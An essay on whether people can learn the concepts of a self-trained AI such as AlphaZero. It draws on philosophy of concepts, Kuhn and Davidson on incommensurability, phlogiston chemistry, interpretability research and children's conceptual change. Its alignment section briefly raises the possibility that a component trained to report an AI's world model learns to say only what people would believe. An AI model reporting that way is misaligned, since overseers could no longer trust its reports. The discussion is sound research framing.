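# Can humans learn the concepts of an AI that trained itself?

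## What does it mean for two minds not to share categories?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns a task also learns ways of grouping the things it encounters. Some systems learn from human examples and pick up human groupings from them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, had no human examples and became stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. It may sort chess positions in ways that no player has thought of. Whether people could learn such groupings, or only something similar, is partly an old question about concepts and partly a new experimental one.

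### Concepts and ontologies

A concept is a way of grouping things that its holder can apply to new cases and use in reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main candidates: a representation in the mind, an ability, or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. The ability view is the most useful here because abilities are easy to test. On that view, someone who has the concept CAT can tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about cats.

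A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of "cat" is all cats. Its inferential role is what people conclude from applying it (this animal probably hunts mice), together with what leads them to apply it (whiskers, a meow). Two concepts can have the same extension but different inferential roles. In a standard philosophical example, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals, but they are different concepts, because learning that a surgeon has removed an animal's kidneys doesn't let us conclude that its heart is gone.

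Inferential theories differ on how much of the inferential role two people must have in common to share a concept. PhilPapers' *inferential theories of concepts* distinguishes a local view, on which a few inferences matter, from a holistic view, on which many or all of them do. No two people believe exactly the same things about cats, so on the holistic view, strictly speaking, no two people would share the concept. A workable standard for learning a machine's concept therefore has to be something like the agreement between two people who both plainly know what a cat is, rather than perfect identity.

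AI researchers use the word "ontology" for the set of objects, properties and categories with which a mind or model describes the world. Two minds fail to share categories when the ontology of one contains a concept that the other lacks. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows that humans may never acquire some concepts, either because of their intellectual limits or because the sun destroys human life first.

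### Eight tiles, sorted two ways

Eight tiles can cover every combination of shape (square or triangle), color (black or white) and size (large or small). Psychologists have used sets with this structure since a 1961 experiment by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins. There are 70 ways to assign four of the tiles to group A and the other four to group B (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1996, *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*).

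Ann sorts the tiles by shape, which is useful because the squares fit the square slots in her tray. Ben carries a magnet and sorts the tiles by whether they have an iron core, which Ann can't see. Four of them do: the small white square, the large black square, the small black triangle and the large white triangle. Each of Ben's groups contains two squares and two triangles, so his categories cut across Ann's. His groups are also evenly split by colour and by size.

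Suppose Ann has no notion of iron or magnetism. She can still describe Ben's group in her own words by listing its four tiles. If she is clever, she can shorten the list to a rule: Ben's tiles are the ones with an odd number of the features "square", "black" and "large". Her description is correct for all eight of these tiles.

Ann's list nevertheless lacks what made the group useful. She can't use it to classify a new tile, such as a grey hexagon, and it gives her no reason to expect the listed tiles to set off a metal detector. She does worst when a tile changes. If the small black triangle is painted white, it looks just like the small white triangle, which is not on her list, so she takes it out of Ben's group even though the iron is still inside. She would misclassify every other tile in the set in the same way if it were repainted.

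| Tile | Ann's group | Iron core, before and after painting | Ann's list, after the tile gets the other colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small white square | Square | Yes | No |
| Small black square | Square | No | Yes |
| Large white square | Square | No | Yes |
| Large black square | Square | Yes | No |
| Small white triangle | Triangle | No | Yes |
| Small black triangle | Triangle | Yes | No |
| Large white triangle | Triangle | Yes | No |
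| Large black triangle | Triangle | No | Yes |

So the list is right about eight tiles out of eight, and after a coat of paint it is right about none.

Ann could patch it by noting that these four tiles set off the detector, that they stick to a refrigerator door, and so on. Each patch repairs only one inference, and only for those four tiles. Ben needs no patches, because the iron explains all these facts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science draws a similar contrast between categories such as "water" or "dog", which support sound generalisations, and arbitrary classes such as "round and green things".

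(The example cheats a little. The reader already has the concept of iron and can see at once what Ann is missing. With a concept that only a machine has, nobody starts out in that position.)

Ann's problem is that she has only one of the two schemes and is trying to use it in place of the other. The fact that the schemes cross isn't the cause, since one person can easily hold both. *A probabilistic model of cross-categorization* (Shafto, Kemp and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of steak, which is high in iron because it is a meat and often comes with wine because it is a dinner food. In the seven studies in *Food for thought* (Ross and Murphy, 1999), people used both kinds of category to reason about food, and each kind was better suited to some inferences than to others.

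Which groupings are easy to learn also depends on how the learner perceives the objects. In the 1961 experiment, people learned groups that depend on a combination of two features, such as "black squares and white triangles", faster than groups that follow one feature but have exceptions. Nosofsky and Palmeri gave 288 students problems of the same logical form, but used patches of colour that varied in hue, brightness and saturation, which people find hard to attend to separately. With the colours, the two-feature grouping was harder than most of the groupings with exceptions. Learning was also slower overall, and Nosofsky and Palmeri caution that other differences between the experiments might explain the reversal. If they are right that perception matters, though, no grouping is simple in itself, and one that is easy for a network, given the features it computes, might look to a person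 like an arbitrary list.

### Translation, acquisition and distortion

Ann's encounter with Ben's group can end in three ways. She may translate it into an equivalent concept that she already has or can build from those she has. She may acquire a new concept, perhaps by borrowing the magnet, without finding an equivalent in her old vocabulary. (Philosophers call two systems incommensurable when there is no common vocabulary into which both translate without loss.) Or she may distort it, forming a different concept that agrees with Ben's only on familiar cases.

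The list is a crude distortion, and Ann would probably notice it herself. "The heavy tiles" is a subtler distortion. Iron makes a tile heavier, so Ann can now sort the grey hexagon, and she may keep sorting correctly for years before somebody hands her a tile with a lead core. Until then, neither she nor Ben has any sign that they mean different things.

Testing whether a learner has acquired a concept faithfully therefore takes more than familiar cases. The learner should also sort new cases, chosen so that likely distortions of the concept would lead to different answers. A second test is whether the learner draws the same inferences as the original holder, for instance that the hexagon will stick to the refrigerator. These tests correspond to the two abilities in the philosophers' account of CAT.

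The remaining test is to predict whether an object stays in its category after it is changed. If someone replaces the iron in Ann's heavy tile with lead, the tile is still heavy, but it no longer belongs in Ben's group. Developmental psychologists have tested children this way by asking whether a dog that surgeons altered to look like a raccoon is now a raccoon. The children mostly answer that it is still a dog.

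*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives a mathematical version of the same check for an agent that must carry its goals from an old model of the world into a new one. It proposes a map from each state in the new model to a probability distribution over states in the old one. To check the map, one translates a situation into the old model, predicts there what some action will do, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. A smaller discrepancy means a better map. Ann's list translates every unpainted tile correctly but fails this check for the action "paint the tile".

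### Networks, activations and self-play

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers by passing them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the sum. Training automatically adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to improve the output a little. Programmers choose the layout of the network and the measure of success, but they don't specify the categories. If grouping certain inputs together helps, training tends to produce weights that make the network respond to that grouping.

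When AlphaZero's network processes a chess position, each layer produces a long list of activations, the numbers that its units compute for that input. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and assume that it corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the direction and adding up the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. The positions with high scores are something like the machine concept's extension. Its inferential role would be the effect of those activations on the rest of the computation and, in the end, on the choice of move. Assuming a single direction has worked well in many networks, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss concepts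 that the network encodes in some other way.

In self-play, a system produces its own training data by playing against copies of itself. It starts out playing badly. After each batch of games, training adjusts the weights towards the moves and judgements that led to better results, and the improved version plays the next batch. AlphaZero learned chess this way from the rules alone, without human games or advice about what makes a position good. People invented the board, the pieces and the object of the game, but they gave AlphaZero no way of sorting positions beyond what the rules contain.

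A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, by contrast first learns by predicting human text, which already divides the world into cats, debts and insults. It can hardly predict the next word well without tracking those divisions, though it may track them imperfectly or add others of its own. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that a language model's notion of sentiment, or of good code, differs from the human one. But such a model started from human categories, and the dispute is over how far it has moved away from them, so it is a weaker case of a mind that never shared ours. Developers also train language models by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, where the model has less human wording to imitate, so the contrast is not absolute.

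### Two overlapping circles

In 2022, Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. One, H, contains humans' concepts and the abilities that come with them. The other, M, contains the same for machines. Schut and colleagues argue that most research has looked only at the overlap. They looked for concepts that only machines have, and tried to teach some of them to four chess grandmasters.

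They illustrate that part with move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished commentators, but it is an imperfect example of a mind without human categories, because AlphaGo, unlike AlphaZero, began by imitating human games. One surprising move also doesn't establish a concept unless somebody can show that a general pattern lay behind it. Hewitt and colleagues, who reproduce Kim's diagram, say that nobody yet understands what that pattern was.

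Concepts can also be partly shared, though the circles make sharing look like a yes-or-no matter. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts which seem to lie in the overlap would differ on careful inspection. The overlap is large if agreement on familiar cases is enough, but it shrinks if a concept must also pass the tests on inferences and changes, and some of what seemed shared then counts as distortion. Partial matches do occur in chess networks. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read off the network's activations. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that the match in another strong chess network was good in the early layers and much weaker in the deeper ones.

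Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that humans and machines categorize the world differently. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, think the evidence mostly suggests the opposite. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have singled out the likely meanings beforehand. People can interpret a great deal inside neural networks, and different networks seem to arrive at similar internal representations. But Wentworth and Lorell grant that nothing guarantees shared categories, since two models can make exactly the same predictions using quite different internal variables.

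They then prove when a translation must exist. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations. Each explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable, and anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about one observation from the other. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if either observation alone determines hers. The condition is necessary because Bob might use either observation as his hidden variable, and Alice's must then be a function of that observation. For example, any chunk of a gas in equilibrium reveals the gas's temperature, and the temperature accounts for everything that distant chunks have in common.

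Ben's iron meets the condition too, for the magnet and the metal detector. Anyone who predicts both as well as Ben does, and can explain why the two agree, has a variable, whatever its name, from which they could deduce whether iron is present. This is somewhat encouraging for people who hope to understand machines, but the theorem applies only where the two sides already make the same predictions, and a superhuman chess program is interesting because it predicts things that people don't. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists, and a person might be unable to find it or use it during a game.

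### Why the question matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that do what people want. People say what they want in human concepts, but the system acts on its own model of the world. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the things humans care about in that model. The tutorial *ontology identification* describes it as giving a goal to an advanced agent whose way of representing the world will probably change in ways its builders did not foresee. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses a deliberately easy goal, making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent comes to describe matter in terms that don't include atoms, someone or something has to decide which arrangements in the new description count as diamond. "Healthy" and "free" are harder because they don't even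 have a crisp definition to start from. One could train a component to report on the AI's model in human terms, though it might learn to report only what people would believe anyway. One could also try to teach people the machine's concepts, but their understanding would have to hold up in situations the AI had altered. In those situations, Ann's list went from eight right answers to none.

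## Can a concept be impossible to translate and still be learned?

Instead of patching her list, Ann can borrow Ben's magnet and learn a concept that she could never have assembled from "square", "black" and "large". If so, a person can learn a concept that she can't translate. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian and philosopher of science, came to believe that something similar happens when people learn the science of another age. He thought philosophers had overlooked this because they assumed that anyone who can learn a concept can also translate it.

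### Theories without a common vocabulary

Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend each borrowed the word "incommensurable" from mathematics in 1962. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. People can still compare the two lengths as precisely as they like. The diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn repeatedly protested that scientists can compare incommensurable theories too.

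Kuhn and Feyerabend meant slightly different things by "incommensurable". Kuhn used it for everything that makes rival schools of scientists talk past each other, including their problems, their standards and even what they see. Feyerabend used it more narrowly, for two theories where the principles behind one rule out the basic concepts of the other, so that their predictions can't even contradict each other. For example, "the ball fell down" means to an Aristotelian that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, and to a Newtonian that gravity pulled it towards the earth. Looking back in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) wrote that both had claimed that nobody can define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other, because words such as "force" or "element" change their meaning with the theory.

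Kuhn later narrowed the thesis from whole theories to small clusters of terms that people have to learn together, and to the way those terms divide things into kinds. He held that two kinds in the same vocabulary may not overlap unless one includes the other. "Dog" and "mammal" meet this rule because all dogs are mammals, and "dog" and "cat" meet it because no dog is a cat. Ptolemy's astronomers counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. Their two kinds overlap, since Mars belongs to both, but neither includes the other. By Kuhn's principle, no single vocabulary can contain them both.

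A modern astronomer could try to translate Ptolemy's "planet" by adding the word "Ptolemy-planet" and listing its members. The list would get the extension right, as Ann's did for her eight tiles. But Ptolemy's followers also used "planet" to state laws, and they expected the sun to circle the earth like the other planets. The astronomer has only the list unless she adopts those expectations too, and then she has two conflicting views of what the sun will do. Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, does allow people to add the old terms, provided they keep them strictly apart and reserve them for a special purpose. Feyerabend likewise objected only to mixing the two sets of concepts in one argument, not to one person using both on different occasions.

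The principle looks too strong as it stands. "Meat" and "dinner food" overlap without either including the other, yet people use both words without trouble. Kuhn would have to reply that these aren't kinds in his sense, because no competing laws depend on them. That reply is fair, but it limits the thesis to overlapping categories that create contradictory expectations about the same thing. A grandmaster could add a chess program's categories to her own if they overlapped with hers the way "meat" overlaps with "dinner food". But if they contradict what she expects of a position, she has to set some of her own categories aside while she uses them.

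### What was dephlogisticated air?

The best-known test case comes from eighteenth-century chemistry, and the philosopher Sankey examines it in detail in *Translation Failure Between Theories*. Many chemists of the time explained fire by phlogiston, which they called a "principle", meaning a basic ingredient that gives a body some property, in this case the ability to burn. On their theory, burning wood releases phlogiston into the air, and so does a hot metal as it crumbles into a calx (now called an oxide). A flame in a closed jar goes out because the air can absorb only so much phlogiston. Heating the calx with charcoal, a rich source of phlogiston, restores the metal. Antoine Lavoisier reversed this account. On his theory, a burning substance takes something in from the air, and the metal is the simple substance while the calx is the compound.

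Joseph Priestley, a phlogiston chemist, heated the red calx of mercury with a burning lens and collected the gas it gave off. The gas was good to breathe, and things burned better in it than in common air. He reasoned that the calx must have taken up phlogiston, since it had turned into a metal, and that the gas must be air that had lost its phlogiston and could absorb much more. He named it "dephlogisticated air". Lavoisier, who learned from Priestley how to make it, named it oxygen.

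Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen in one sense, because the gas in his jar was oxygen. But he defined the phrase as air without its phlogiston, and phlogiston does not exist. In 1978 the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed deciding what the phrase refers to separately for each use. Where Priestley is talking about a sample in front of him, a modern reader should translate the phrase as "oxygen". Where he is talking about whatever remains when phlogiston leaves the air, the reader should translate the definition and conclude that the phrase refers to nothing. A chemist could then sort the truths from the errors in Priestley's writings without learning a new concept.

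Sankey objects that Kitcher's method breaks a connection Priestley relied on. A French translator can render "bank" as *rive* for a river and *banque* for a financial institution without losing anything, because the two meanings are unrelated. Priestley, however, meant one thing by "dephlogisticated air" throughout. He thought he had discovered that the gas in the jar was the very air his theory described. Suppose a translator has to render his claim "this gas is dephlogisticated air". If the last two words become "oxygen", the reader can't see why Priestley expected the gas to feed a flame so well. If they become "air without its phlogiston", the reader can see why, but the translation breaks the rule that the phrase becomes "oxygen" when it refers to samples in jars. Kitcher's method preserves what each use of the phrase referred to, but loses the inferences that connected the uses.

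Nothing in Lavoisier's chemistry has the role of phlogiston, which was thought to be in wood before it burned and whose departure was the burning. A quick translation of "phlogiston" is "the stuff that escapes when something burns", but Sankey points out that this would make it identical with Lavoisier's caloric. Lavoisier believed that oxygen gas contains caloric, a fluid of heat, and that burning releases it, so caloric came from the gas rather than the wood.

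Caloric, like phlogiston, doesn't exist. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* points out that caloric was just as hypothetical, and that phlogiston had detailed links to observations and practical operations. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that phlogiston chemists got some of the causal structure of the world right, and that some of their central terms can be regarded as referring to real things. So anyone who learns the concept of phlogiston properly will pick up some sound inferences, for instance about what charcoal does to a calx, along with a mistaken view of what exists. This is a reason not to dismiss a machine's concept merely because nothing in current human theory corresponds to it.

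### Translating and becoming bilingual

Kuhn's eventual view was that people today understand Priestley by learning his language. Kindi (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Relation Between Kuhnian Incommensurability and Translation*, traces how he first advised scientists who could not understand each other to become translators, and later took the advice back. In the strict sense Kuhn adopted, a translator works from a manual that gives, for every string of words in one language, a string in the other with the same truth value. A learner, without such a manual, picks up the new words from people who use them and keeps them apart from her old ones. She may then understand sentences in the new language that she can't translate into her old one.

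Kuhn's main example is the way students learn "force" and "mass". They need to know some words beforehand, for bodies, places and speeds, but definitions play almost no part in teaching them the new terms. Teachers show them examples, such as a stretched spring or a straining muscle, and also cases that look similar but don't count. One example is rarely enough. Students learn some of the terms together with a law. For instance, they learn what mass is while learning that force equals mass times acceleration.

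Old intuitions make new concepts harder to learn. A child thinks a thrown ball moves because of a force, while a spinning top or a falling stone moves by itself. For Newton, all three involve forces, and only motion in a straight line at constant speed needs none. Kuhn remembered that a contrived demonstration, a block of ice sliding across a sheet of glass, helped him unlearn the child's view.

Students who have seen different examples can still end up using the terms in the same way. Kuhn compares them to people whose maps of the United States have different coordinates but who all find Chicago in the same place. Sankey sets a stricter standard for translation, requiring that both terms have their reference fixed in the same set of ways. The disagreement matters for machines because AlphaZero arrived at its concepts through millions of games against itself, which no person will ever play.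 Someone who has studied a few dozen of its positions would hardly meet Sankey's standard, but she might meet Kuhn's if the new concept stood in the right relations to everything else she knew about chess.

The psychologist Susan Carey, who extended the idea of incommensurability to children's concepts, defended it using the phlogiston chemists' word "principle", which matches no modern scientific term. She argued that a historian who keeps the word and explains it in a note is teaching the reader some of the old language rather than translating it. If the historian instead uses different modern words in different passages, the text is, in her view, too disjointed to count as a translation.

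The philosopher Edward, in *Translation, history of science, and items not on the menu*, objects that no single notion of translation rules out both a disjointed text and a note that defines the old word in modern terms. If translating means expressing the same propositions, both count as translations, as long as each sentence in the text is accurate. If it means enabling rival scientists to understand each other and argue, the disjointed text fails but the note succeeds. Edward admits that he can't prove his case, since somebody might come up with a better notion of translation.

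The objection works against notes that are definitions. But if students don't learn "force" from a definition, the note on "principle" may have to be a short course in phlogiston chemistry, with furnace work and exercises, and few people would call that a translation. Edward can still say that, on his second notion, the course ends the incommensurability. Someone who wants to learn a machine's concepts can agree, because she only needs the course to teach them. Kindi also denies that translation is all or nothing. She thinks someone fluent in both languages can always look for a solution that suits the purpose, although no general rule would have produced it.

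Kuhn took the example of the language learner from W. V. Quine, who had drawn a different conclusion from it. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, a villager says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" could also mean "undetached rabbit part", since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist might try asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the local expression he translates as "is the same as" could also be translated as "belongs to the same animal as". With enough adjustments to the rest of the translation, either reading of "gavagai" fits the result of any test. Quine concluded that rival translation manuals can fit everything the villagers are disposed to say, and that no fact makes one of them correct.

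Quine thought there were many possible translations, while Kuhn thought there is often none. Kuhn added that Quine's linguist is really a language learner. But Quine wrote, in a remark that Kindi quotes, that "it makes no real difference" whether the linguist becomes bilingual.

This indeterminacy is less of a problem than it sounds for someone learning a machine's concept. A linguist who settles on "rabbit part", and adjusts everything else to match, will agree with the villagers about every case, including new ones and ones somebody has tampered with. Tests can expose a distortion such as Ann's "heavy tiles". No test can distinguish rabbits from rabbit parts, but no sorting or prediction depends on the difference. The practical difficulty is that a real learner sees only a little of the behaviour, which many distorted concepts fit as well as the right one does.

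### Davidson's argument

Donald Davidson thought the whole idea of radically different concepts was confused. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) begins with the extreme case, a language from which we could translate nothing significant.

1. People have different conceptual schemes only if their languages fail to translate into each other.
2. To credit somebody with a wholly alien scheme, we would therefore need some way of recognising their activity as language without translating it.
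3. Perhaps a language is whatever organises the world, or experience. But nobody can organise a closet except by arranging the things in it. The speakers would have to pick out objects or events much as we do, and then we could translate a good deal of what they say.
4. Perhaps instead a language is whatever yields theories that fit the evidence. But for a theory to fit all possible evidence is just for it to be true.
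5. An alien scheme would thus have to be largely true but untranslatable.
6. We don't understand truth apart from translation. By the logician Alfred Tarski's test, an account of truth for German must tell us that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and the second half of that statement translates the German.
7. So we can make no sense of a scheme that is true and untranslatable.

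Davidson then considers partial failure of translation. At first an interpreter knows only which sentences people accept, and that depends on both what they mean and what they believe. To get started, the interpreter has to assume that they are right about most things. Even then, some of what they say will seem odd. If your friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a "yawl", he may have mistaken one kind of boat for another, or he may use the word differently. Davidson holds that no general principle or evidence can force us to attribute such a difference to people's concepts rather than their beliefs, and that we could therefore never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts.

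The bilingual learner is a problem for step 2. She knows the other language is a language because she speaks it, and she learned it without translating. She is also well placed to say which of its sentences have no counterpart in her first language. Kindi cites the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who describes such people as having acquired "a second first language".

Davidson could reply that she can teach the rest of us whatever she has learned, and that it then becomes part of our language too. He teased Kuhn for being "brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution" in modern words. Hilary Putnam objected more harshly, calling it "totally incoherent" to declare Galileo's notions incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. Kuhn replied that he had first learned the old language and then conveyed what he had understood as well as he could.

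The disagreement is partly about what counts as one language. If English includes every word that English speakers could ever learn, Davidson is right, but only trivially. Sankey compares only the special vocabularies of two theories, each a small part of English. Translation between them can fail while the rest of English makes the failure easy to describe. Davidson himself allows that one language may have predicates whose extensions no predicate of another matches, and that local breakdowns make sense against a background of successful translation. The first point is hard to deny, since there are more ways of grouping an infinite stock of things than there are phrases to describe them. Kuhn's later thesis requires only local failures of this kind. The same is true of the chess case, where AlphaZero and a grandmaster share the board, the pieces and the rules, so any failure to share concepts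 is local.

Davidson's point about the yawl holds up better. We can describe Priestley as having a concept that modern chemists lack, or as having false beliefs about oxygen, and it is hard to see what evidence would decide between the two descriptions. A learner doesn't have to decide. If she can sort samples as Priestley did, draw his conclusions and predict what he would expect after a change, she has learned what she wanted to learn under either description.

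Davidson also considers a case in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but we cannot translate Plutonian into English. He answers that we would have to wonder how we knew that the Saturnians were translating. That is a good reason to doubt that any particular Saturnian is translating, and people would have the same doubt about a chain of AI systems in which each one explains a stronger one. But it does not follow that the Plutonians have no concepts of their own.

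### Concepts that nobody could learn

Kuhn assumed that, with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can understand anything that people say in another. But his evidence consists of people learning from people. He found Aristotle very hard to understand, but Aristotle had the same kind of brain as he did. A machine may not, so its concepts could be unlearnable even if Kuhn was right about every case he studied.

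In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argued against Davidson by imagining people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could never understand some of the truths that we understand. Likewise, there might be beings who grasp things that we never could. If one of the permanent nine-year-olds used Davidson's reasoning to conclude that every truth must be expressible in his own language, he would be wrong. A review of Nagel's book in *The New York Review of Books* similarly suggests that perhaps we can't grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics, just as a dog can't understand calculus.

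Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, finds this unconvincing as it stands, because Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our grasp but doesn't answer his opponents' reasons for departing from that view. That seems a little hard on Nagel. If an argument would lead the nine-year-olds to a false conclusion, we should at least ask why we can rely on it when they can't. Still, Davidson argued that we could never recognise radically different concepts, and that is compatible with their existing.

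With machines, we also have a kind of evidence that Davidson left out. If the nine-year-olds played chess against us and lost every time, they would have good reason to think we understood something about the game that they did not, even if they couldn't translate a word of our explanations.

Edward adds a chess example, which shows that a lack of concepts isn't the only obstacle. A child who knows the rules watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain that the other side could force checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but she can't follow. Tests show that she can manage simpler checkmates but will never manage this sort. She has every concept that the explanation uses, including "king", "move" and "checkmate", but she can't take in the whole explanation. So a truth can be beyond someone even when it is fully translatable into her vocabulary. A patient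 student can also learn phlogiston chemistry, even if it can't be translated into our vocabulary.

Colin McGinn gave the pessimistic view its usual name, cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never give it a grasp of that property. Different minds may be closed to different properties, so a monkey may be able to grasp something that no rat could. McGinn argued that human minds are closed to the property of the brain that explains consciousness. On his view, the property is natural, but we cannot conceive of it because neither introspection nor studying brains leads us to it.

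Nagel (1998) calls his position close to McGinn's "but without his pessimism". He blames the failure so far on our present concepts, which might develop further. We would expect a long run of failure on either view, so it is hard to tell from the record which is right. People went for centuries without Newton's concept of force, which students now learn at school.

### Explanatory Optimism

At the other extreme, the physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human explanation is universal, in the way that some computers are. Any machine with a certain modest set of abilities can run every program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch believes that explanation has a similar threshold, which people have crossed and dogs have not. On this view, minds beyond the threshold differ only in speed and memory, and people can extend both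 with paper and machines. The comparison with the dog and calculus then fails, because the dog doesn't explain anything at all.

Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from running a program to understanding it. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out AlphaZero's arithmetic by hand and arrive at its move without knowing why the move was good. Deutsch needs the stronger claim that anything a mind understands can be explained in a way that people could follow.

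Suppose the child in Edward's chess example writes down every line of play in a notebook. The defender replies three times before the fourth move of the attack. With three legal choices each time, the complete proof has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 lines, and she can check them in an afternoon. With thirty choices each time, it has 27,000. She could still check them all in principle, and she would then know for certain that the checkmate was there. Deutsch's followers can say that she has overcome a limit of memory. Someone who agrees with Nagel will say that she has verified a result but still doesn't see what the players saw. A short explanation that covered most of the lines at once would satisfy both sides, but one may not exist.

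Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) extend the dispute to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Like Kim, they begin with two overlapping circles of human and machine concepts. Some of the machine's concepts outside the overlap may become understandable with effort, translation or good explanations. They call those that remain incomprehensible to people "alien concepts".

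They also describe alien concepts as effectively untranslatable into human terms, as if that meant people couldn't learn them. If Kuhn is right, people can learn concepts they can't translate. An Aristotelian couldn't have translated Newton's "force" but could have learned it, as in a sense every schoolchild does. If a concept only has to be untranslatable to count as alien, a superhuman chess program may well be full of alien concepts, and many of them may be teachable. If it also has to be impossible for people to learn by any route, there may be very few alien concepts, or none.

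Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind, given enough time, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. In the weak form, they can understand most of its important behaviour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer the principle as a conjecture and say they give no arguments for its truth. They do argue that interpretability research can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true, but a field's need for a principle isn't evidence for it. The relevant kind of intelligence also needs defining, because both forms apply only within "some explanatory complexity class" and they leave it to others to work out what such a class might be. Until someone does, a defender of the strong form can explain away any apparent counterexample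 by assigning it to a higher class.

The weak form is easier to believe, but it implies less than it seems to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that one might measure "most" by the share of the variation in a network's behaviour that people can explain. A chess program could pass this test if people could explain 95 per cent of its moves, but the other 5 per cent might include every move that a grandmaster would want to learn from.

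## How do children acquire concepts they could not express before?

Kuhn wrote mostly about students and scientists, who already have many concepts to draw on when they learn a new one. Small children have far fewer, yet by about the age of twelve most of them reason about weight, life and the number seven in ways they couldn't have stated at three. Susan Carey, who has spent much of her career studying how this happens, thinks children build concepts that they previously had no means of expressing. Some of her critics reply that the children had the materials for these concepts all along, and others that the children only changed their minds about the facts.

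### Short worms

*Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (Carey, 1988) describes a mother who had heard about one of Carey's talks and doubted that a four-year-old's concept of a baby differs from an adult's, so she questioned her son. He agreed that pigeons have baby pigeons, and added that dogs have baby dogs and cows have baby cows. When she asked whether worms have baby worms, he thought for a long time and said that worms have short worms. She could call those babies if she liked, he said, but then she might as well talk about baby rocks. He explained that babies are small, helpless versions of bigger creatures that look after them, and that big worms can do so little that a small one can hardly do less.

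Most learning adds or corrects beliefs and leaves concepts unchanged. Someone who finds out that crickets have ears on their legs needs no new idea of an ear. Carey thinks the boy's concepts differed from an adult's and that he didn't just have a false belief about worms, though she grants that one answer can't prove it. The evidence has to come from how a concept is used together with related ones.

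*Science Education as Conceptual Change* (Carey, 2000) describes several signs that a concept itself has changed. One concept may split into several. Preschool children have a single notion of "not alive", where adults distinguish between dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent. Two concepts may merge, as when children come to see both animals and plants as living things. A concept's core may also shift. One boy thought helplessness made something a baby, whereas an older child thinks of a baby as offspring and of its helplessness as a consequence.

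A missing distinction matters only when the earlier concept has no place in the later system. Adults, for example, have no use for a concept that lumps dead grandfathers together with tables. A two-year-old who can't tell a collie from a poodle is also missing a distinction, but adults can still use that child's concept of dogs.

A person can learn many facts about a subject without acquiring its basic concepts. Johnson and Carey found this in people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that lowers IQ but leaves language relatively intact (*Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology*, 1998). As Carey recalls in *Becoming a Cognitive Scientist* (2022), all ten adults they tested knew about as many facts about animals as children over twelve, but did no better than four-year-olds on tasks about basic biological concepts. One woman had read several vampire novels, but when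 Johnson asked her why vampires bite people's necks, she concluded that they "must have an inordinate fondness for necks".

### Weight and density

Jean Piaget had claimed that young children do not distinguish size from weight. *On differentiation* (Smith, Carey and Wiser, 1985) tested this claim with 78 children aged three to nine in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts. The children predicted which cubes would fit into a box, and which would make a foam-rubber bridge collapse onto a toy alligator. Some cubes were big and light, others small and heavy. A child with a single concept for size and weight should do worst on these cubes. But the children made only 11 errors in 624 answers about the box, and their errors about the bridge were slightly more common on cubes that were big and heavy or small and light.

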